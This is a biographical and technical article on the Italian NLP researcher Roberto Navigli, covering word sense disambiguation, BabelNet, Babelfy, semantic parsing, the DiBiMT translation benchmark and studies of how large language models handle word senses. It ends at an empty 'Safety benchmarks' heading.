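# Roberto Navigli: career and work, from BabelNet to the Minerva language models

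## What did Roberto Navigli study, and what problem did he take up?

Roberto Navigli (born 1978) is an Italian computer scientist and a full professor at Sapienza University of Rome. He works on natural language processing (NLP), which builds computer systems that analyse or produce human language. His best-known work is BabelNet, a multilingual network of word meanings that he built with European Research Council funding, and he now leads Minerva, a family of language models trained from scratch on Italian and English. He started with the narrower question of how a computer can tell which meaning of a word a writer intends.

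Roberto Navigli has spent his career at Sapienza University of Rome, apart from short stays in Britain. According to the university, he received his degree in computer science in 2001 and his doctorate in the same subject in 2007. His supervisor was Paola Velardi, a professor of computer science who had worked on artificial intelligence and language since the 1980s. His thesis won the 2007 Marco Cadoli prize, which the Italian Association for Artificial Intelligence gives for the best doctoral thesis in the field. He visited the School of Informatics at Edinburgh in 2006 and 2008 and the Department of Informatics at Sussex in 2007 and 2008. He was a researcher at Sapienza from 2007 to 2010 and an associate professor from 2010 to 2017, and he has been a full professor since.

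Navigli changed departments at Sapienza University of Rome. An older university profile, *Biografia di Navigli, Roberto*, comes from the Department of Computer Science. He was still there in August 2016, according to the biographical notes in *Semantic Representations of Word Senses and Concepts* (2016), a tutorial by Navigli, José Camacho-Collados, Ignacio Iacobacci and Taher Pilehvar. Sapienza now lists him in the Department of Computer, Control and Management Engineering.

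### Which bass?

Most common words have several meanings, and readers usually pick the right one without noticing the choice. Navigli (2009) opens *Word Sense Disambiguation*, his survey of the field, with two sentences: "I can hear bass sounds" and "They like grilled bass". A program that looks up "bass" finds both a low-frequency tone and a fish, and the word alone doesn't show which is meant. The evidence is in the neighbouring words, such as "hear" for the tone and "grilled" for the fish.

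Word sense disambiguation (WSD) is the task of making that choice by computer. For each word in a text, the program chooses the sense that fits the context (occasionally more than one) from those listed in a dictionary. Each word has its own set of senses, so WSD involves a separate classification problem for every word in the vocabulary. The original reason for WSD was translation. Italian "penna" can be translated into English as "feather", "pen" or "author", and a translator has to know which sense is meant to choose the right word.

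The definition depends heavily on the dictionary. Dictionaries differ on whether a knife used to chop vegetables and one used to stab somebody are the same sense of "knife", and so do people. In the studies that Navigli collected, human annotators chose the same sense only 67% to 80% of the time when the senses were fine-grained, against about 90% when they were coarser. A program's score is hard to interpret once it rises above the rate at which people agree.

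For English, the usual dictionary is WordNet, which a group at Princeton University wrote for computers to use. Its basic unit is the synset, a set of synonyms that share one meaning. The synset for the ordinary motor car is {car, auto, automobile, machine, motorcar}. "Car" also belongs to four other synsets, including those for a railway carriage and the cabin of a lift, so WordNet gives the noun five senses. Version 3.0 has about 155,000 words in over 117,000 synsets. Each synset has a short definition, called a gloss, and links to other synsets, which record, for example, that a car is a kind of motor vehicle and that flesh is part of a fruit. These links make WordNet a graph, so a program can follow them from one meaning to related ones as well as look up words.

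### Written down or learned

A dictionary of this sort is one of two broad ways to give a computer word meanings. People write down the meanings and the relations between them, and the program reasons over what they wrote. Anyone can inspect and correct the result, but the program can use only what somebody thought to enter.

The other way is to learn from text. In the WSD of the 2000s, this mostly meant supervised learning, in which annotators marked the correct sense of each word in a collection of texts and a program worked out which clues went with which sense. For "bank", a program might learn that "account with bank" points strongly to finance and that "the left bank" points, more weakly, to a river. Supervised systems generally scored higher than their rivals, but labelled examples were scarce. SemCor, the largest hand-labelled collection when Navigli wrote his survey, had around 234,000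 labelled words, which is few once divided among a whole vocabulary.

Language models take learning much further and don't need sense labels. A language model estimates which token, a word or part of a word, is likely to come next in a text. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to do this on very large amounts of text. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The number of parameters is the usual measure of a model's size. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, and uses raw text. Pretraining from scratch means starting with random parameter values instead of those of an existing model. Such a network has no entry for "bass" that someone could look up. Whatever it has learned about the fish and the low notes is spread across its parameters.

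### Structural Semantic Interconnections

Navigli's thesis was about a dictionary-based algorithm called Structural Semantic Interconnections (SSI), at a time when the field was moving toward statistical methods. In the journal account, *Structural Semantic Interconnections*, Navigli and Velardi (2005) conceded that statistical methods had replaced the early knowledge-based ones. But they argued that recent comparative tests had exposed the limits of statistical methods, and that large machine-readable dictionaries had made the knowledge-based approach worth another attempt.

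Navigli and Velardi also had a practical use for word sense disambiguation. *Learning Domain Ontologies from Document Warehouses and Dedicated Web Sites* (Navigli and Velardi, 2004) described OntoLearn, a program that collected technical terms from websites and arranged them in a hierarchy of concepts. To place a compound like "computer terminal" in the hierarchy, a program has to identify which kind of terminal is meant.

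A short competition paper from July 2004 has the procedure in detail. There Navigli and Velardi, in *Structural Semantic Interconnection*, begin by turning each candidate sense into a small graph. The sense sits at the centre, the other nodes are WordNet synsets, and the graph stops three links out, a limit they found by experiment. The graph for the first sense of "market" takes in goods, trading, merchandise and commerce. Most of the links are WordNet's own, such as kind-of and has-part. SSI adds others from outside WordNet's explicit relations:

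- a gloss link, from a concept to another that its definition mentions;
- a topic link, which comes from texts with hand-labelled senses;
- a domain link, which comes from subject labels such as food or sport.

SSI counts a chain of links between two senses as evidence that they support each other only if the chain fits a grammar of about 50 rules, because long chains can join concepts that have little to do with one another. The two researchers wrote the rules by hand after looking at the chains between words whose senses they already knew. *Consistent Validation of Manual and Automatic Sense Annotations* (Navigli, 2006) lists some of them, including one that accepts any unbroken run of kind-of and part-of links. Each rule has a weight, and a chain's weight is the sum of the weights of the rules that produce it. The weights came from training on labelled text such as SemCor, so SSI was not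 entirely independent of the supervised approach, although it needed no labelled examples of the particular word being disambiguated.

The algorithm then keeps two lists, one of settled senses and one of pending words. Words with only one sense in WordNet go straight on to the settled list, and they fix the context for everything else. (If there are none, SSI guesses the likeliest sense of the least ambiguous word, or runs separately for each sense of a chosen word.) For every sense S of every pending word it computes

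score(S) = the sum of the weights of all permitted chains from S to the settled senses.

An average can replace the sum. SSI adds the best-scoring sense of a word to the settled list, which gives the next round more senses to connect to. When no sense of any remaining word scores above zero, SSI stops and leaves those words without an assigned sense.

An example in the 2004 paper is WordNet's definition of "retrospective", "an exhibition of a representative selection of an artist's life work". For extra context, SSI also uses the definition of the broader concept, art exhibition, which mentions paintings and statues.

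1. "Artist" and "statue" have one sense each, so they join "retrospective" on the settled list.
2. Two kind-of links lead from "retrospective" to the second sense of "exhibition". Chains of three and six kind-of links lead from "statue" to "art" and "object".
3. "Art", now settled, leads to "painting".
4. A topic link joins "artist" to the twelfth sense of "life", the one that means a biography.

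That last choice is impressive, since a program that simply took the commonest sense of "life" would have missed it. "Selection" and "representative" stay unresolved. (The paper's final answer also includes a sense of "work", although its own trace leaves that word pending.)

### How well it worked

Navigli and Velardi entered three versions of their system in the gloss-disambiguation task at Senseval-3, part of a series of international word sense disambiguation competitions. Precision is the share of a system's answers that are correct. Recall is the share of all test words that it answers correctly, so a skipped word counts against recall but not precision.

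| Version of SSI | Words attempted | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main run, with a minimum score | 39.1% | 82.6% | 32.3% |
| Less greedy search, with a minimum score | 49.7% | 75.3% | 37.5% |
| First-listed sense wherever SSI had no confident answer | 99.9% | 68.5% | 68.4% |

The main run assigned senses to well under half the words, and about four in five of those senses were correct. It did best on nouns, with 86.0% precision and 44.7% recall. On verbs, recall fell to 13.5%. The two researchers defended accepting low recall for higher precision, arguing that a search engine may benefit from disambiguating only a few words of a query if it gets those right.

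Navigli and Velardi found 313 patterns in which they thought the official answers clashed with WordNet's own structure, and the organisers removed these patterns from the test. The answers may well have been wrong, but the removal probably helped a system built on that structure, which makes the figures harder to interpret.

SSI's best published result came in 2007, at the renamed SemEval competition, in a task that used coarser senses. According to Navigli, SSI reached 83.21% accuracy on 2,269 words, against 82.50% for the best official entrant and 78.89% for a baseline that always picks the first-listed sense. SSI ran outside the official competition, and Navigli was one of the task's organisers. Its lead over the best entrant was small, under one percentage point. Its margin over the baseline seems more telling, because few systems of the period could beat that baseline on running text.

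Besides its accuracy, SSI had the advantage of returning the chains behind each choice, so a person could see why a sense was chosen and overrule it. Navigli used these chains in Valido, a tool he built to help editors settle disagreements between annotators. In a test on 360 sentences, 79% of Valido's suggestions were correct, but it found the right sense for only 48% of the disputed words. The graphs also revealed mistakes in WordNet, such as a link that confused a Swiss canton with the Chinese city of Canton. WordNet's maintainers corrected most of the errors Navigli reported.

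### The limits of a hand-made dictionary

SSI can link two words only if its dictionary contains a connection between them. In *Supporting Large-Scale Knowledge Acquisition with Structural Semantic Interconnections*, Navigli gave the example of a sentence about a stranger who thanks a man profusely, with one arm around his shoulders, as if he were an old friend. SSI linked "arm" to "shoulder" but found no link between "stranger" and "thank", or between "old" and "friend", which readers would expect to be linked. More links do not always help. WordNet has many links for "hospital" both as a building and as an institution, and for "I spent three days in that hospital" the chains of links supported both senses.

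Navigli's method also depended on a hand-written grammar, which he came to see as a drawback for research. In *An Experimental Study of Graph Connectivity for Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation* (2010), he and Mirella Lapata of Edinburgh pointed out that a grammar which admits only meaningful chains yields an idealised graph, so nobody can tell whether a good score comes from the method or from the grammar. They tried doing without the grammar, instead joining all the candidate senses in a sentence through WordNet and comparing ways of ranking them. Counting each sense's links did as well as or better than the more elaborate measures.

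Changing the dictionary made a large difference. They ran the same methods on a version of WordNet to which Navigli had added roughly 60,000 links between words that commonly go together, such as "drink" and "water". Performance on ambiguous words rose by about 10 percent in most cases. The links had taken a lot of work to build. Navigli drew the word pairs from published dictionaries and websites, people chose the sense of one word in each pair, SSI selected the sense of the other, and people checked the result.

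In his 2009 survey, Navigli treats this shortage as a problem for the whole field, known as the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Nearly every WSD method needs either labelled text or a rich dictionary. Both are expensive to make by hand, and the work starts again with each new language or specialist subject. The survey became a standard introduction to the field, and ACL Wiki's *Word sense disambiguation resources* lists it among the introductory works. Navigli later co-wrote a successor, *Recent Trends in Word Sense Disambiguation* (Bevilacqua, Pasini and colleagues, 2021), which reported that advances in learned representations had carried systems past the 80% ceiling that human agreement had seemed to set. The highest-scoring systems were hybrids that combined neural networks with the definitions and links of a semantic network.

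## What did his two European grants produce?

To address the shortage of machine-readable knowledge, Navigli had a program assemble it from existing sources. He and Simone Paolo Ponzetto, then at Heidelberg University, built the first version of BabelNet this way from WordNet and Wikipedia. Their paper presenting it, *BabelNet* (Navigli and Ponzetto, 2010), came out in July 2010, about six months before Navigli's first grant from the European Research Council (ERC) began.

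The European Research Council (ERC) funds individual researchers in open competition. It awarded Navigli a Starting Grant of €1,288,400 for MultiJEDI (Multilingual Joint Word Sense Disambiguation), which ran from 1 February 2011 to 31 January 2016, according to *From MultiJEDI to MOUSSE* (Basile and Navigli, 2018). The grant paid for the expansion of BabelNet, which already existed, although the *Final Report Summary* on CORDIS, the European Commission's website for research results, lists BabelNet's creation among the project's objectives.

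### Many languages at once

In *What a Beautiful Multilingual World*, the slides for a Paris talk, Navigli (2013) gave MultiJEDI two objectives: to create knowledge for all languages, and to use all languages to disambiguate one. Other languages can help with disambiguation because languages divide up meanings differently. English "spring" can be a season, a source of water or a metal coil, while Italian has "primavera", "sorgente" and "molla". A program that can use the Italian words can look for evidence about each meaning separately, and another language may separate meanings that share a word in Italian. In *Joining Forces Pays Off*, Navigli and Ponzetto (2012) applied this idea by running a graph-based method across several languages and combining the evidence.

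Navigli also used his slides to show why he thought statistics alone were not enough. In a sentence about films and music, a leading translation system of the time had translated "rock" as "roccia", the Italian for stone. In a sentence about the density of underground rock, it had left "rock" in English, which an Italian reader would take to mean the music.

### Matching Wikipedia to WordNet

BabelNet combines WordNet and Wikipedia in one graph, treating every WordNet synset and every Wikipedia article as a node. WordNet organises ordinary English concepts carefully but has few names. Wikipedia is more loosely structured, but it has articles on millions of people, places and specialised subjects, and links each one to its counterparts in other languages. In BabelNet, WordNet's links keep their labels, such as kind-of and part-of, and Wikipedia's hyperlinks become links of an unspecified type.

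The hard part is recognising when an article and a synset are about the same thing. Navigli and Ponzetto's program collects a set of context words for each. For a Wikipedia article w, the context Ctx(w) consists of any label in the title (such as "aircraft" in "Balloon (aircraft)"), the titles of the pages it links to, and the main words of its categories. For a WordNet sense s, the context Ctx(s) consists of its synonyms, the terms directly above, below and beside it in the hierarchy, and the content words of its definition. The program then counts the words in common and adds one:

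score(s, w) = |Ctx(s) ∩ Ctx(w)| + 1

To get a probability, it divides by the total score of all pairings between the word's WordNet senses and its Wikipedia articles:

p(s, w) = score(s, w) / Σ score(s′, w′)

The method matches the article to the most probable sense, or to none if there is a tie. Since the divisor is the same for every sense of a word, the most probable sense is always the one with the largest overlap. The method skips this calculation for words with a single meaning in both sources.

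For example, the context of the article "Balloon (aircraft)" includes "aircraft", "wind", "airship" and "lighter-than-air". The context of WordNet's first sense of "balloon" includes "aircraft", "craft", "airship" and "lighter-than-air", and that of the second sense, the toy, includes "toy", "doll" and "hobby". On these words alone, the first sense scores 4 and the second scores 1, so the program matches the article to the first sense.

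Counting shared words ignores how closely the words are related. The longer journal version, Navigli and Ponzetto (2012), in *BabelNet*, added a method that uses WordNet's links. Morgado da Costa (2014), in *BabelNet and Word Sense Disambiguation*, a lecture at Nanyang Technological University, reproduces the formula:

score(s, w) = Σ e^−(length(p) − 1)

The sum runs over every path p, up to a maximum length, from the sense s to any sense of any word in the article's context. A direct link adds 1, a path of two links adds about 0.37 and a path of three adds about 0.14. Navigli's slides show five such paths for "balloon": direct links to "aircraft", "gondola" and "aerostat", a two-link path to "airship" and a three-link path to "buoyancy". Their sum is about 3.5. The method resembles the SSI algorithm of his thesis, but uses path length in place of the hand-written grammar.

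### Filling the gaps by translation

Once the program has matched an article to a sense, Wikipedia's links between languages supply most of the translations. For the balloon they gave German "Ballon", Spanish "aerostato" and Italian "pallone aerostatico", but nothing in French or Catalan.

Navigli and Ponzetto used Google Translate to fill in missing words, despite mistakes like the one with "rock". Instead of translating each word on its own, they had the system translate English sentences that used it in the right sense, taken from SemCor and from Wikipedia passages that linked to the article. Their program then kept the most common translation in each language, so an occasional error would be discarded. This method added French "mongolfière" and Catalan "globus" as words for the balloon.

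### How accurate was it?

To test the matching, Navigli and Ponzetto had an annotator look for the right WordNet sense for each of 1,000 random Wikipedia articles, and the annotator found one for 505. The word-overlap method reached 81.9% precision and 77.5% recall. Its accuracy was 84.4%, counting correct decisions to leave an article unmatched. Always choosing WordNet's first-listed sense, a strong baseline on running text, got only 24.3% right. That was about as good as guessing, because Wikipedia covers rare meanings as well as common ones.

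About one decision in six was therefore wrong. Navigli pointed out in 2013 that this affected only the 50,000 or so synsets where the two sources overlap, and that accuracy on frequent words was about 91%. People have since corrected many of the remaining errors. By version 5.0, experts had checked more than 90% of the matches, and Navigli, Bevilacqua and colleagues (2021) put precision above 99.5% in *Ten Years of BabelNet*. The reliability of the matches owes much to manual work, which the original method was meant to avoid.

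The 99.5% figure covers only the matches between the two sources, not the foreign words attached to each meaning. Navigli and Ponzetto tested those words in 2010 on 600 synsets in each of five languages. About 95% of the words were correct for concepts found only in Wikipedia, around 80% for concepts found in both sources, and around 72% for concepts found only in WordNet (67% in French). The WordNet-only entries relied on machine translation, often with very few example sentences, and some were words such as "stammel" that large bilingual dictionaries also lack. BabelNet was thus better on names and encyclopaedic topics than on less common ordinary words.

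BabelNet was still far larger than what it replaced. The number of additional WordNet concepts for which it had German words was about nine times the total number of concepts in the hand-made German resource.

### Babelfy and NASARI

BabelNet has concepts and names in the same graph, so a program can use it to do WSD and entity linking together. Entity linking matches a name in a text to the person, place or organisation it refers to. *Entity Linking meets Word Sense Disambiguation* (Moro, Raganato and Navigli, 2014) described Babelfy, a system that does both tasks.

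Babelfy first lists every BabelNet entry that a word or phrase in the text might refer to. It accepts partial matches, so a surname can bring up everyone who has it. This produces many candidates, most of them wrong. Babelfy then links the candidates that are related in BabelNet and searches the resulting graph for its densest part, the group with the most links per member. In a text that mentions Paris, Hector and Troy, it would favour the Trojan prince over the French capital, because the prince has links to the other two.

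Finding that group is the central step. Navigli and his co-authors called their procedure a 2-approximation, which, for the standard form of the problem, means that the group found is at least half as dense as the densest one. The idea that the right meanings should support one another goes back to SSI, but Babelfy weighs the candidates for the whole text together, while SSI settled one word at a time.

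Moro and colleagues reported the best results to date on both tasks, across six datasets. Moro (2014) announced the system with support for 50 languages, which rose to 271 as BabelNet grew. The CORDIS description of Babelfy as able to "understand text written in any language" is an exaggeration. In 2021, Navigli and colleagues wrote more cautiously that systems of this type did not perform as well as supervised ones, although Babelfy still had few competitors that could do both tasks in so many languages.

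NASARI, which José Camacho-Collados, Taher Pilehvar and Navigli published in its full form in 2016, represents each BabelNet concept as a separate vector, or list of numbers. Word vectors of the period gave each word only one vector, so "bass" had the same vector whether it meant the fish or the low notes, and the more common meaning could obscure the other. Each number in a NASARI vector corresponds to a term, and the terms that matter most in the Wikipedia pages about the concept have the largest numbers. A program can compare two vectors to judge how similar the meanings are, and a person can read the terms to see why.

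### From six languages to 3,086

| Version | Date | Languages | Synsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | January 2013 | 6 | 5.6 million |
| 2.0 | March 2014 | 50 | 9.3 million |
| 3.0 | December 2014 | 271 | 13.8 million |
| 4.0 | February 2018 | 284 | 15.8 million |
| 5.0 | February 2021 | 500 | 20.3 million |
| 5.3 | uses data from November 2023 | 600 | about 23 million |
| 6.0 | November 2026 | 3,086 | 21.5 million |

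The dates up to 5.0 come from Navigli and colleagues' survey, although Navigli was already showing version 2.0 online in November 2013. The early growth came mainly from new sources. Version 2.0 added OmegaWiki, a collaborative dictionary, and 2.5 added Wiktionary and Wikidata. Version 4.0 drew on 47 sources, up from 14 in the previous release.

A language is counted as covered if BabelNet has words or names in that language attached to its synsets, even if there is no full dictionary and no program works well in the language. The 600 languages listed for BabelNet 5.3 include Hittite, Sumerian and Tocharian B, which nobody has spoken for many centuries. Version 5.0 had 500 languages but included wordnets, the dictionaries modelled on WordNet, for only 33. XL-WSD, a multilingual test of disambiguation that uses BabelNet, includes 18 languages. Those two numbers are probably a better guide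 to how many languages BabelNet covers in depth.

A word sense in BabelNet is one word or expression attached to one synset in one language. Version 6.0 has 15.8 billion senses, or more than 700 per synset on average. Most are presumably names spelled the same way in different languages. Between versions 3.5 and 3.6, the number of senses rose from 119 million to 746 million while the number of synsets stayed at 13.8 million, so the sense count depends heavily on what the compilers choose to include.

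The fall in synsets from BabelNet 5.3 to 6.0 probably results from cleaning, and the smaller network may well be better. For the new version, the team revised the matches between BabelNet and all its sources, which can merge duplicate entries. It also improved the filters that remove Wikipedia pages that aren't about a single concept, such as lists and disambiguation pages.

Version 6.0 also uses large language models to write definitions. One pipeline extracts definitions from Wikipedia, checks them automatically against the source text and corrects them where needed. Another translates WordNet's definitions into other languages. BabelNet now has around 270 million definitions, twice as many as version 5.0.

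### Errors, gaps and the licence

BabelNet's links are, on average, much less informative than WordNet's. Of the 2.1 billion links in version 6.0, only about 364,000 are WordNet's labelled relations. Others come from Wikidata and have specific labels, such as "author", but a link from Wikipedia records only that two things are related. Navigli and colleagues also noted in 2021 that BabelNet lacked common-sense facts that people don't bother to write down, such as that a football has to be inflated.

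Some gaps in BabelNet only show up when it is used. Martínez Lorenzo, Maru and Navigli found in *Fully-Semantic Parsing and Generation* (2022) that its only meaning for "rest of the world" was a team of players from many countries. BabelNet also has no entries for pronouns or conjunctions. Some concepts have a word in only one language, such as Spanish "espeto", a traditional way of cooking freshly caught fish, so a shared synset gives a translator no equivalent word in other languages.

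BabelNet's Creative Commons licence also limits people to using and adapting it for non-commercial purposes, and they must credit it and share their adaptations on the same terms. A company that wants BabelNet in a product needs a separate agreement. Babelscape, which maintains BabelNet, has a professional edition called WordAtlas.

### MOUSSE and whole sentences

To understand a sentence, a reader has to work out who did what to whom, as well as what each word means. This was the subject of Navigli's second grant, an ERC Consolidator Grant of €1,497,250 for MOUSSE (Multilingual, Open-text Unified Syntax-independent SEmantics). The project was planned to run from 1 June 2017 to 31 May 2022. Navigli's own page also gives 2022 as the end, but EU reporting appears to run to May 2023, which would fit a one-year extension.

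MOUSSE focused on semantic parsing, which turns a sentence into a formal representation of its meaning. Basile and Navigli compared the field to WSD before MultiJEDI, with few good resources and most of those in English. The project first produced some of the missing resources. VerbAtlas sorts BabelNet's verb meanings into about 450 groups, called frames, and gives their participants readable roles such as Agent. SyntagNet has over 78,000 hand-made links between concepts that often occur together, which SSI had needed and WordNet lacked.

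CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 3*, which runs to November 2021, also credits the project with a neural WSD system that learned from English examples and then worked on other languages. It claims that knowledge-based methods now rivaled supervised neural ones. Navigli and colleagues were less optimistic in their survey the same year.

The most popular notation for semantic parsing was Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), which represents a sentence as a graph. Its nodes are mostly English words, which can be ambiguous even when the sentence is in English. In *BabelNet Meaning Representation*, Navigli, Blloshmi and Martínez Lorenzo (2022) gave the example "The student's mouse is on top of the external hard drive". AMR records only "mouse", without specifying whether it is a device or an animal. They proposed BabelNet Meaning Representation (BMR), which uses BabelNet synsets and VerbAtlas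 frames instead, so that a sentence and its translations can share one graph.

Martínez Lorenzo and colleagues then built it. Their example was "The students and their parents will take the plane at the last minute", and the two notations treat it as follows:

| Part of the sentence | AMR | BMR |
|---|---|---|
| students | a person who studies | the synset for a learner enrolled at an educational institution, marked as plural |
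| will take | an English frame that also covers acquiring and choosing | a frame for moving by means of something, marked as future |
| role of the people travelling | ARG0 | Agent |
| plane | the word "plane" | the synset for the aircraft |
| at the last minute | two nodes, "minute" and "last" | one synset for the whole idiom |

To get training data, they converted an existing collection of 59,255 English sentences and their AMR graphs. A linguist checked the idioms and other multiword expressions, and a WSD system chose most of the synsets. The system could not assign synsets to some expressions, so 8% of the nodes for content words have none, and about 72% of the graphs are complete.

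They then trained neural models to write sentences from the graphs and compared the output with the originals using BLEU, which measures overlap in wording. BMR scored higher than AMR in all four languages tested, with 50.7 against 44.8 in English and 31.4 against 29.0 in Italian. Most of the English gain came from changes other than the BabelNet synsets. Adding number, tense and aspect to AMR raised its score to 49.0. A version with all of BMR's changes except the synsets reached 49.8, so the synsets added less than one point.

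BMR scored lower than AMR at turning English text into graphs, 78.6 against 82.1, because the parser has to choose a meaning for every node. When the team used the graphs as an intermediate step in translating from English, BMR did better than AMR in German, Italian and Spanish, but the version of BMR without synsets roughly matched the full version and did better in German.

BMR's results also pose a problem for the idea of a representation free of any language, because the successful version keeps a word next to each synset. When the researchers removed the words, the English score fell to 45.7 and the German score dropped below AMR's. They argued that this was partly because BLEU penalises correct synonyms, such as "put up with" for "tolerate", and partly because the underlying language models had been trained on words, not synset codes. Both explanations are plausible, but the results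 fall well short of MOUSSE's stated aim of semantic parsing in any language.

### The ERC's list of 15

In May 2021, while MOUSSE was still running, the ERC included Navigli's two projects in its list "15 ways ERC transformed science". Sapienza University of Rome's *Two Sapienza projects in the Erc top list* (2021) calls the list a ranking and "a sort of the top 1% of proposals funded". The occasion was an event for the ERC's 10,000th grant winner, where Navigli was one of three featured speakers.

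"Ranking" seems too strong. In the European Research Council's *Science stories*, the phrase is a label on feature articles about funded research, including Uğur Şahin's mRNA cancer vaccines and Sonia Seneviratne's work on extreme heat. The list looks like an unordered set of showcase examples. The ERC evidently regarded the two projects as among its best stories, which is a real distinction but not a scientific assessment that they had transformed their field.

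## What do his research group and company do, and what posts and honours has he held?

Navigli did the work for both grants with his research group at Sapienza, which has continued since they ended. It began as the Linguistic Computing Laboratory and is now the Sapienza Natural Language Processing Group, or Sapienza NLP. Its stated aim is to combine explicit knowledge, such as a knowledge graph, with neural networks, an approach known as neuro-symbolic. It is funded by ERC grants, other EU and national projects, and Babelscape, the company Navigli co-founded. The last headcount it published, from around 2019, was four postdoctoral researchers and 12 doctoral students, which is large for a group in Italy. In 2020 it had four of the nine Italian papers at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main conference.

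### Ambiguous words in translation

In 2013 Navigli complained that a translation system had rendered the "rock" in rock music as stone. His group later built a test for this kind of error, called DiBiMT, short for "Disambiguation Biases in Machine Translation". *DiBiMT* (Campolungo, Martelli and colleagues, 2022) introduced the test for five target languages and won ACL's award for best resource paper. *DiBiMT* (Martelli, Perrella and colleagues, 2025) extended it to eight languages, including Italian, Chinese and Slovene. Navigli co-wrote both papers.

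Each item is an English sentence containing an ambiguous word, with lists of good and bad translations of that word. For "He poured a shot of whiskey", good Italian translations include "bicchierino" and "goccio", and bad ones include "sparo" (a gunshot) and "iniezione" (an injection). A program converts the words in a system's translation to their dictionary forms and looks for them in the two lists.

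accuracy = good / (good + bad)

Translations that match neither list, or both, don't count. Another score gives more weight to rare meanings. If μ is the meaning's rank by frequency, with 1 for the commonest, then

score = Σ μ · good(μ) / Σ μ · (good(μ) + bad(μ))

so a mistake on a word's fifth most common meaning costs five times as much as a mistake on its commonest.

The researchers took 948 candidate sentences from WordNet and Wiktionary and draft translations from BabelNet. Six annotators rejected about 30% of the sentences, which left 667. They also removed almost 60% of BabelNet's suggested translations, from 22% in Spanish to 95% in Slovene, and supplied about two thirds of the final good translations themselves. BabelNet did much better in its 2010 accuracy tests, but those measured something different, since a word can be right for a concept and still not fit a particular sentence.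 Martelli and colleagues attributed the rejected translations both to this mismatch and to errors in BabelNet.

Navigli (2026) reports in *Is Word Sense Disambiguation Dead in the LLM Era?* that about 70% of GPT-4's translations were suitable on average, and around 60% in some languages. This result is out of date, because GPT-4 dates from 2023. The test sentences are also deliberately difficult. The average test word has more than ten meanings, and the intended one is on average about the fifth most common, so the error rate on ordinary text would be much lower.

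### "Superhuman" scores

Navigli and 11 others wrote *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Tedeschi, Bos et al., 2023). By then, programs had overtaken the human scores on several popular language tests, and the paper disputed some researchers' description of these results as superhuman. It grew out of a workshop in Rome for BabelNet's tenth anniversary and won an outstanding paper award at ACL 2023.

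Much of the argument concerns SuperGLUE, a set of ten English tasks. The best programs beat the human score on six of them, but the programs answered the full test, while on most tasks people answered only a sample. For BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, the human score came from 100 questions, or about 3% of the test. People scored 89.0, and the best of the leading programs scored 92.4. A score based on 100 questions can easily be off by six points, so this lead is weak evidence that the program does better than people.

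Sampling doesn't explain every case where programs outscored people. The programs' largest lead, 7.8 points, was on the reading task MultiRC, where people had answered the whole test. Tedeschi and colleagues pointed to faults in the official answers and to the annotators' undisclosed pay. In one item, "Mass of the object" is marked correct and "The object's mass" is marked wrong. Annotators on another task were paid $3.60 an hour.

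Programs can also score well for the wrong reasons. One question-answering model's score fell from 76% to below 2% on questions where neither the question nor the answer had appeared in its training data. Tedeschi and colleagues wanted test designers to train and pay people properly, publish each person's answers, and ask both people and programs to explain their choices. They conceded that their evidence didn't show that people are better than programs.

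The programs they discussed were specialised systems that predate the current generation of chatbots. When researchers tested ChatGPT in early 2023, it did worse than both people and those systems. The scores are out of date, but the advice about measuring people fairly applies to newer models too.

### Do language models understand word senses?

*Do Large Language Models Understand Word Senses?* (Meconi, Stirpe and colleagues, 2025), with Navigli as last-named author, tested 16 LLMs with between one billion and several hundred billion parameters. Each model received a sentence, a word from it and WordNet's definitions of that word, and had to repeat the right definition. The table compares the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, with ConSeC, a specialised WSD system that Navigli had helped to build, on the same items. The scores are roughly the percentage of words each got right.

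| Test | GPT-4o | ConSeC |
|---|---|---|
| Main test, 4,917 words | 82.3 | 83.0 |
| New test from news sources, 5,549 words | 84.3 | 82.2 |
| 42 subject areas, 370 words | 76.8 | 56.6 |
| Hard cases, 476 words | 45.6 | 7.4 |

The researchers labelled the news test themselves, so no model could have memorised the answers. GPT-4o's good score on it makes it unlikely that the model did well on the older tests simply because it had seen them. The comparison on hard cases favours GPT-4o, because it uses words that earlier specialised systems had got wrong. On the rest of the main test, ConSeC scored 88.5 and GPT-4o 85.0.

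On 400 words chosen at random from the main test, the expert scored 91.25% and GPT-4o scored 82.5%. Many of the mistakes both made were between similar definitions. Meconi and colleagues classed 25 of GPT-4o's 70 errors as serious, and 2 of the expert's 35. In one serious error, GPT-4o took "started" in "started to cross the street" to mean a startled jump. With those 25 errors corrected, GPT-4o would have scored 88.75%.

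GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B then had to explain words with no list to choose from. An annotator accepted 96% to 97% of GPT-4o's explanations and up to 98% of Llama's. This task is probably easier, since a loose explanation can be acceptable without distinguishing between meanings that WordNet separates. There was no human score for comparison. The models did less well when they had to write three new sentences using a word in the same sense. On the two larger test sets, about a third of GPT-4o's answers kept the right meaning but copied the pattern of the original sentence.

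The study covers only English, and it measures whether a model can identify or explain a meaning, which is a narrower question than whether the model understands it. Several generations of models have followed GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024, so the nine-point gap to the expert may no longer exist.

### Is word sense disambiguation dead?

At the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in Singapore, Navigli discussed whether much work remains in WSD, his field since his doctorate, if general models can match programs built for the task. On the same trip he spoke about LLMs and word senses at the National University of Singapore and gave an invited talk at a workshop on neuro-symbolic methods.

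Navigli's answer is "Not quite". He accepts that LLMs now choose between meanings as a by-product of their general ability, so a translation or question-answering product may no longer need a separate WSD component. He also cites a 2025 experiment in which Pierpaolo Basile and colleagues trained a medium-sized LLM specifically for WSD. The model scored about 86.5% in English, higher than the best specialised systems.

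Navigli argues for keeping WSD because models do worse on rare meanings, specialised subjects and languages other than English, where they tend to fall back on a word's most common meaning. In one experiment he describes, researchers replaced the ambiguous word with an invented one, so that a model had to work out the meaning from context alone. GPT-4's accuracy was about 56%, compared with roughly 70% on a multiple-choice test with real words. He concludes that WSD should continue as a diagnostic test of models' knowledge of words, covering more languages and scoring rare meanings and specialised subjects separately.

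That is a much smaller role than WSD had in MultiJEDI, where it was meant to be a working component. The argument is convincing for the models he discusses, but most of its evidence comes from GPT-4, GPT-4o and other models from the same period. A diagnostic is only useful while good models still fail parts of it, so the conclusion needs checking against newer models.

### Safety benchmarks

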